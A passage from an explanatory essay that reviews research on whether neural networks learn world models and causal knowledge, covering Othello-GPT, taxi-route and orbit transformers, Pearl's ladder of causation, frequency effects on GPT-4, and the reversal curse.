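The probes always did better with the original meanings than with the altered ones, so they did not do all of the interpreting themselves. The differences are small for the flipped meanings, probably because the flipped path is often a mirror image of the original and easy to derive from it. The differences are larger for the adversarial meanings but harder to interpret, because four of the five adversarial commands turn the robot, compared with two of the original ones. This may make the robot's direction harder to follow regardless of what the network represents. The largest probe shows the smallest drops, as one would expect if a larger probe can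 do more of the interpreting itself.

Even a perfect control shows only that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it. The vision model LLaVA-OneVision, for example, contained information about a dog's fifth leg that hardly affected its answers. Jin and Rinard did not edit the network's representation of the robot's position, so their study provides only evidence of the first grade.

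### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The edits to Othello-GPT tested one move at a time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why legal single steps can be weak evidence of a world model. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

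Longer continuations are more informative. A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode implies that if two states are really different, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from the theorem. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows differ in the correct way after two sequences that lead to different states.

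The experimenters applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they computed from the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on random routes, and a third on slightly varied shortest routes. The third did about as badly as the first on the compression and distinction tests. To imitate detours, the experimenters sometimes replaced a transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one.

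| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of true differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
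| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the routes that a network produced. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required it. The resulting map of Manhattan had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random departures from a correct map.

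The impossible map and the breakdown under detours came from different networks. The published map came from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours well. Its representation of the streets was incoherent in places but good enough to find another way to the destination in most cases.

The other network was trained only on routes without wrong turns. Its low distinction score is also partly due to the test, which counts every legal street as a possible continuation. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. This mismatch does not explain the network's low compression score, because the shortest route from a given corner to a given destination is the same however the driver reached the corner.

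Random routes, like the large vocabularies in Li and Webb's experiments, seem to have made it harder to do well by learning particular cases. But the random-route network was also larger and was trained on 91 million sequences, compared with 2.9 million for the other network, so variety may not be the only cause. The two original Othello networks showed a similar difference. The one trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on all three.

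Language models trained on ordinary text showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this score is weak evidence about current models.

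### Orbits without Newton's law

A taxi driver needs to know where the streets are but not why they are there. In physics, a network could learn to predict movements without learning the forces behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

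F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems for which an ellipse is no help.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

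They then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. Its predictions of the force were poor, although a few examples should be enough for a network that already represents what the force depends on. In five samples of these predictions, a program that searches for formulas found five different ones, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), but never Newton's law. The same search did find Newton's law in the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases.

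The comparison gives the simple program an advantage. A planet that is tiny compared with its star follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions reveal almost nothing about m₁, on which the force depends. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their masses, but the formula was still wrong.

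Three commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly in a small test. They received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, with no hint that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the missing values. Their training text certainly contained Newton's law, but they did not apply it.

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. The orbit study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, its representation of position was too distorted to give the accurate distances needed for a law of gravity.

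Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions a network could use and probed for the components of the force and the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives the share of the variation that a linear probe recovered.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
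|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's law itself suggests why two positions lead to the force. If a planet moves from r₀ to r₁ in a short time Δt, its next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the movement in a straight line. A network that has only r₀ and r₁ can improve on the straight line only by computing something close to a. The probe's success is therefore less surprising than it looks, because the force is nearly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the right output.

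With 100 positions, a network can fit the ellipse and follow it, and these networks made the more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues also count the ellipse as a world model, though one that lacks the governing mechanism. They speculate that only a network with the force law could handle radically new situations, but they did not test this. They also did not edit the networks' representations of the force or the ellipse, and their world was simpler, with every planet orbiting the same star.

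### World model or local rules

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks behave as if they relied on task-specific heuristics. They cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong in which jylin04 and colleagues similarly argue that Othello-GPT's computations amount to many local rules rather than a coherent world model. Nikankin and colleagues also used the phrase "bag of heuristics" to describe how language models do arithmetic.

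Some of the evidence from inside Othello-GPT supports this view. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board, which suggests that the network doesn't always compute the board first. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule, such as checking whether an empty square has certain neighbours, may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use both the board and some simpler rules.

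The third grade of evidence is also mixed for Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on 100 examples. A network that represents the board should give the same label to different orders of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one that had never trained on Othello. It also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. But when the new task was to predict which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network had learned something reusable about the board, though 100 arbitrary labels were not enough to reveal it.

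A set of local rules can also make up the rules of Othello. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken row of the opponent's discs lies next to the square with one of the player's own discs behind it. Listing every combination of square, direction and row length gives 960 patterns for the whole board. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot keep stepping along a row until it reaches the end, so a list of patterns is a natural way for it to apply the rule. A network with all 960 patterns would have the complete rule for legal moves, while one with 700 of them and a few rough guesses would have a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two descriptions, with the network updating a representation of the board and then predicting legal moves from it, and individual units following rules about the board.

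*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) raises a different objection, arguing that the recovered board describes only the state of a single game and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. Evidence from probes alone is open to this objection. The edits answer part of it, because a network that turns an impossible board into the right set of legal moves must apply the rules in some form.

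A network can learn a world model from statistics, so the two are not alternatives. Othello-GPT could learn about the board only from statistical dependence among moves, as the weak reading of the critics' claim requires, but edits to its internal activations show that it learned more than shallow regularities. Networks differ in how much of the state they represent, how accurately they represent it, and which tasks they can use it for.

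Much of this variation follows from the training loss, which rewards a network for tracking part of the state only if that part affects its predictions. In random games of Othello, almost any disc can matter a few moves later. On shortest taxi routes, most of the streets a driver could take never matter. The mass of a small planet orbiting a large star makes no difference to any position in the data, so the loss would not reward a network trained only to predict those positions for representing it.

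## Causes and interventions

The direction of cause and effect often makes no difference to a network's training data, just as the mass of a small planet made no difference in the orbit experiments. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, Judea Pearl noted that an equation linking an approaching storm to a falling barometer looks the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which one causes the other. A network can forecast storms from barometer readings without this information. The direction matters only for predicting the effect of an intervention, such as whether holding the barometer's needle up would prevent a storm.

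### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, together known as the ladder of causation:

1. Association: how likely is Y if I see that X is 1? This is the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = 1).
2. Intervention: how likely is Y if I make X equal 1? Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it.
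3. Counterfactual: given what happened, what would have happened if X had been different? One of Pearl's examples is "What if I had finished high school?"

Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next. For example, suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1. X could be a coin toss that Y copies with a probability of 80%, or Y could be the coin toss and X the copy. Both could also copy a hidden third variable, each independently with a probability of about 88.7%.

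| Mechanism | Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 | X = 1 when someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden variable causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

All three mechanisms produce the same observed data. A network that predicts Y from X reaches its lowest loss by outputting 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0, whichever mechanism produced the data. A billion more examples would only make these two estimates more precise.

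*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. Some of these questions may still be answerable from those data, and extra assumptions about the mechanism can sometimes reveal which variable is the cause. The theorem applies to a human statistician as much as to a neural network, because the missing information isn't in the data.

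Experiments do not settle counterfactuals either. Suppose trials have shown that 80% of patients recover with a treatment and 20% recover without it. In one possible population, 80% of people recover only if treated and the other 20% only if untreated. In another, 60% recover only if treated, 20% recover anyway and 20% never do. Every trial would give the same result in both populations. In the first population, a patient who recovered with the treatment would certainly not have recovered without it. In the second, there is a 25% chance that she would have, because 20 of every 80 people who recover with the treatment would have recovered anyway.

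Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November preprint by Randall Balestriero, Yann LeCun and Kerda Varaku that proves a similar limit for models that predict the effects of actions. In their example, an unknown current pushes a boat off course. A model trained only on what happened can't determine where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current, however large the model or its dataset.

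The proposed remedy combines the observed outcome with the model's predictions for different actions. In the simplest case, the current shifts the boat by the same distance whatever its heading. The boat's position under the other heading can then be estimated by taking the difference between its observed and predicted positions and adding it to the prediction for the other heading. In four physics simulators, this kind of correction raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. It works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions, which supply information missing from the data.

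### Pearl's change of mind

Pearl long held that the ladder of causation shows machine learning needs more than data. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he argued that researchers should combine data with man-made models of how the data arise. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the data were too sparse and unreliable to interpret without earlier models of how epidemics spread. In *Causal Inference (CI)* (January 2023), he still denied that data-fitting methods such as deep learning could ever acquire causal reasoning.

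By September of that year, Pearl had partly changed his mind. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview for the magazine of the American Statistical Association, he said he'd had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not taken into account that the data might be text, which can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A program that reads the sentence "smoking causes cancer" is making an observation, but the sentence contains the result of other people's work on the second level, intervention.

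Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his own book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT first digressed about the danger of shooting people. After several prompts, it answered correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

Even so, Pearl denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He said it had no structure in which to embed new knowledge, so a user who asked about a vaccination problem with the same causal structure would have to start prompting from scratch.

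Pearl put reinforcement learning, in which a program does intervene, at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can tell which of two moves more often leads to checkmate. According to Pearl, it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of doing two things together when it has only tried them separately. This is true of a program that keeps a separate average for each move. A neural network uses the same weights for many moves, so it will give an estimate for an untried one, but only a test can show whether that estimate is good.

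Pearl returned to the subject in a January 2026 podcast interview, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026). He said that language models summarise world models written by people and do not discover them from data. A model that answers questions about a medical treatment was trained on what doctors concluded from hospital records, not on the records themselves. When Harris asked whether the records could be added to the training data, Pearl replied that the limits of the ladder would then apply, and that more data and computing power would not remove them. He did not withdraw his concession about text, but he now stressed that people had put the causal information there.

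### Reciting causal facts

Shortly before Pearl's revision, *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) presented a more formal version of this view. It compares two ways of learning that temperature falls with altitude. A learner can take measurements in many places and infer the direction of the effect, given suitable assumptions about the noise, or it can read the fact on Wikipedia.

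Zečević and colleagues base their argument on structural causal models, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation coefficient of 0.79, and wealth probably explains both. A causal model of this would have wealth affecting both chocolate consumption and prizes, with no direct link between those two. A second model, which Zečević and colleagues call a meta model, can then include a variable whose value is the causal diagram of the first. Anyone who merely observes that variable, for example by reading that wealth explains the pattern, can answer a question about an intervention, such as whether handing out chocolate would win a country more prizes.

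"Causal Parrots" (2023) conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error. Proving this would require identifying where the facts came from and showing that the right answers were the best ones for the training loss. The paper calls these steps infeasible, or at least extremely hard, so its experiments test only how often models answer causal questions correctly.

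In one set of 20 questions, a model read a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and had to say whether one letter caused another. In a second set, the chains used words, some of them invented, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". A third set had 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table if a ball rolls off it.

| Share of answers correct | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
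|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of letters | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of words | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |
| Everyday physics | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |

When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 also answered all the letter questions correctly. Luminous's score rose to 75% and OPT's to 80%, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 75%. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data included the letter and physics questions, because they had published an earlier version of their work before GPT-4 was trained.

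They did not raise this suspicion about the chains of words, where GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about purely invented things and made its two mistakes on questions that mentioned real things, such as melting poles. No training text could have contained the fact that a Quab causes something, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in the prompt. If the conjecture is about stored facts, these six answers count against it. If "causal facts" also includes the general rule that causes form chains, the conjecture would amount to little more than the claim that the model learned the rule from its data. The questions also include their causal premises, so answering them doesn't show that GPT-4 can infer causes from observations.

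In another experiment, reciting training data should have been enough to answer the questions. The researchers asked about every pair of variables in six small datasets with known causal diagrams, using five wordings, and compared the answers with the diagrams. They scored GPT-4 on five of the datasets, and its F1 score, which combines the share of real links it found with the share of its reported links that were real, was between 0.51 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. GPT-3's answers could change considerably when the question used "causality" instead of "cause". GPT-4 was thus worse at recalling causal links than at combining stated ones. One would expect the opposite from a model that only repeats its training data, though leaked questions could explain the difference.

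Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported high accuracy on a larger collection of 108 pairs of variables. Zečević and colleagues object that the models received only the names of the variables, not the measurements, and that the people who compiled the collection don't guarantee its answers. All these scores are for models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

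### Learning to experiment

Pearl's limit concerns observational data, but a network can also passively receive data from interventions. For example, when it trains on a scientific paper, it receives the results of experiments that other people performed. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, use this distinction to argue that a network could learn how to experiment merely by reading about experiments.

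Suppose that the training data are records of an expert who works with many different systems. In each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches the effects, then uses what she has found to reach a goal. Her experiments follow a fixed routine, which is easy to copy. A network that copies it on a new system will have all the information it needs to work out the causes there. It still has to use this information correctly, but that is an ordinary problem of generalisation, and the ladder sets no limit on it. In the two-variable example, such a network could find out whether X causes Y by setting X to 1 a few dozen times and checking whether Y came out as 1 in about 80% of cases or in about half.

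To test this, the researchers trained a transformer to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. The network had five steps to experiment and then had to make one variable as large as possible. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E was either D or a variable that acted through D.

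The network came close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations between variables. The network's design did not help it treat the five variables alike, since each had its own inputs and actions. But D had influenced other variables in training, and other variables had influenced E, so only the combination was new. Marcus's copying task is harder in this respect, because its last digit never varied in training.

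A follow-up experiment confirmed Pearl's limit as well. The network had to intervene in the test systems, and merely observing them was not enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, on a game described in words. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The player earns a reward for choosing the object that is unique in one of these properties, but is not told which property counts. The player can find out by changing objects, and then has to choose among objects that are each unique in a different property. The prompt contained four example games in which the property that counted was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could also solve games in which the third property counted, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the first two properties,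 so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than its usual performance.

Explanations can also resolve ambiguity in the training data. In another experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. This is an experimental counterpart to Pearl's point about text, because the explanations supplied information that the observations lacked.

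The results contradict the view that passive training can only teach networks to recite causal facts, but they are compatible with the view that the causal information has to come from somewhere. They also depend on favourable conditions: the training records came from an expert who experimented well, the causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and there were few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect networks that learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies than networks trained only passively.

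### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned, however it was trained, to cope with changed conditions. They prove that if its decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough range of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions alone.

The two-variable example shows how this works. Suppose an agent has to guess Y and scores a point if it is right. We tell it that, with probability q, someone will set Y to 0, and that otherwise someone will set X to 1. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess is 1 until q reaches 37.5% and 0 after that. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5(1 − q), and the best guess is 0 for any q above zero. We can therefore vary q, note the point q* at which the agent changes its guess, and calculate

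P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2(1 − q*)).

For q* = 37.5%, this gives 0.8. The agent never reported how X affects Y, but it needed this information to guess well at every q.

If the agent doesn't always make the best decision, the model reconstructed from its decisions will contain errors. If it switched at 35%, then in the worst case it would be right 48% of the time when the best decision would be right 52% of the time, and we would calculate an effect of 0.77. Richens and Everitt call this shortfall the agent's regret, and prove that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows at most in proportion to it.

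The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones that it can't observe, though it is allowed to know what has changed. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers classifying pictures but not playing chess or steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this second restriction. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions to the theorem. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may have learned only some of the causes. *General agents contain world models (2025)* extends this line of work to agents that pursue goals over time. It adds that an agent concerned only with the immediate result can act optimally without learning how likely each action is to lead to each new state.

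This theorem supports Pearl's view that associations are not enough for dealing with every kind of change. But it also means that if a network does adapt this well, one can't dismiss it as a correlation machine just because nobody gave it a causal model. The theorem doesn't establish whether any current language model adapts that well.

Training doesn't necessarily give an agent the causal knowledge it needs. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, however much reward it would gain from having one. Without further assumptions, training on recorded pairs of X and Y will therefore never produce an agent that guesses well at every q.

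## Dependence on how common a task is in the training data

Training data can also contain what a task requires but contain it only rarely. If language models replay their data, they should do well on common tasks and badly on rare ones, and a small change to a familiar task should make them fail. A model that has learned a general method should lose little accuracy in either case. Researchers use four kinds of test to tell these possibilities apart:

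| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What may still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare items | How often the numbers in a question occur in the training text | The task | Common numbers may be easier for other reasons |
| Common and rare tasks | How often the training text shows the task | The kind of procedure | The model's own training text may differ from the text that researchers can count |
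| Direction | Which half of a fact the question gives | The fact | Writers may mention real facts mostly in one order |
| Altered tasks | Names, numbers, conventions or size | The method of solution | The change may also make the task harder |

### Common and rare numbers

Researchers can count how often something occurs in a model's training data only if the data are public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often the first number occurred in the Pile. Their measure is the performance gap,

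Δ = accuracy for the most frequent tenth of the numbers − accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J, the largest of the three models, got 36% of the multiplication problems right, with a gap of 78 percentage points between common and rarer numbers. It got 88% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

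Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the errors. Small numbers and multiples of ten are among the numbers people write most often, and they are also easy to multiply. But size alone can hardly explain why accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24.

The gap also depends on how well the model has mastered the task, and frequency seems to matter most for skills the model has partly learned. A model that gets everything right or everything wrong has no gap. For example, converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and after eight worked examples GPT-J did this with 99.6% accuracy and no gap.

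A model can have a general method for addition and still add common numbers more accurately than rare ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found the helix method of addition in models including GPT-J. That method covers all these numbers, yet GPT-J's accuracy differs by 17 points between the common and rare ones. One possible reason is that training adjusts the representations of common numbers more often, which makes them more accurate.

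Small models can also learn the wrong frequency. *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer on a tenth of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in words. The model learned to write well-formed numbers more than 99% of the time. But it overestimated how often "one" occurs as a number by itself, because the word is also part of many longer numbers, such as "one hundred and nine".

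The transformer also learned a pattern that repeated every ten numbers, in which a number's position can be determined from its last word. It did not learn a pattern in which multiples of 3 had a different probability from other numbers. A number is a multiple of 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so, as with parity, knowing all but one of the digits gives almost no information about whether the number is a multiple of 3.

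### Common and rare versions of a task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares tasks that need much the same procedure but occur with very different frequencies. Its main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

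In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was given a hundred sentences in each of the 25 possible shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in a large sample of web text. With each of the other 22 shifts, it decoded fewer than 3%. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

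Other pairs of tasks showed the same effect:

| GPT-4's task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Spell a word with one letter from each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers serves as a control for the last row. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not difficult for it in general.

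Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain more texts that explain ciphers and fewer forum posts than the web sample.

The cipher results are close to what the critics predict. A program that had learned to shift letters by any number would do as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 1. GPT-4 seems to have learned something more like three separate tables of letters, and a table for a shift of 13 doesn't help with a shift of 2. But a program with only such tables could still decode messages that nobody has encoded before. Testing whether GPT-4 can do this requires sentences that could not have been in its training data.

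McCoy and colleagues replaced some words in ordinary sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffled the order, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. It couldn't have recited the scrambled sentences, because they were new. Its lower accuracy on them shows that it also relied on how likely a sentence was.

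Bayes' rule explains why a model might do this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the message is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second doesn't affect the answer. For an imperfect decoder, several messages remain possible. If the right message fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common, the decoder favors the wrong one by 100 to 9. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to predict errors and do not claim that a model computes these two factors.

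They also did not claim that language models can't do the rare tasks. They asked for answers without intermediate steps to compare tasks under equal conditions. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason at length before it answers. The model did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones.

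The difference between common and rare versions of a task reappeared when the tasks became harder. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences were less likely, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. Sometimes the rarer version only took more reasoning. o1-preview spelled words from the first letters of other words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

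No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests on a leading model from 2026. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) sets up a related test for small models from Google and Meta. The test uses random strings of letters as the coded text and the 26 possible shifts, including zero, as the candidate answers. No shift fits random letters better than another, so a consistent preference must come from the model itself.

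### Facts in reverse order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on a fact in one order often cannot recall it in the other. A model that learns "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person could. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings but always in the same order. To help the model, the training data also included other facts in both orders.

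After training on facts that put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions that began with the description. When questions gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. After training on facts that put the name first, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

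When Berglund and colleagues put a statement in GPT-3's prompt and asked for it in reverse, almost every version of the model answered every question correctly. The model could therefore reverse statements in general, but it did not apply this ability to facts it was learning during training.

A similar pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time. Given the names of those parents, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training, and GPT-4 may have learned not to reveal information about private individuals. But base models without such privacy training showed the same difference.

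Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the curse with a very simple model. Give each name its own input, and let Θᵢⱼ be the score of name j as the next token after name i. Suppose that a training example has j after i, and that the model gives j a probability of p. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, then changes the two weights by

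ΔΘᵢⱼ = η(1 − p) and ΔΘⱼᵢ = 0.

The loss on this example does not depend on the reverse weight, so the weight does not change. The last digit in Marcus's copying task caused the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss on a reversed pair stays high even if the model has seen many other pairs in both orders, and even if names are represented by long lists of random numbers that overlap slightly. They extend the argument to chains. A one-layer transformer that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate examples has difficulty inferring C directly from A, but can do so if it writes down B first.

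*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained on facts in only one order assigns the right answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as every wrong answer. This matches what Berglund's team measured in GPT-3.

More text does not remove the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that most facts are rare however large the corpus is, and a rare fact may occur in only one order. Their remedy is to train on each text a second time with the words reversed but names kept intact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which are less prone to the curse than models that predict text from left to right.

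Such remedies may not teach a model that the two statements express the same fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on facts about invented celebrities. After ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on reversed questions was near 0%. Accuracy rose to 45% when they instead showed the model each training text with some words hidden and trained it to produce the full text. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asked for.

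The model's internal representations of the two directions of a fact were no more alike than those of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although their linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection. This supports the critics on one point, that a network can store a fact in a form it can use only for the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

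Gemma 3 4B is a small model, and there seems to be no equally controlled test of the leading models of 2026. Those models may appear not to have the reversal curse because their training data includes important facts in both orders. A model that reasons before it answers could also list likely candidates and recall the fact about each in the order it learned it.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

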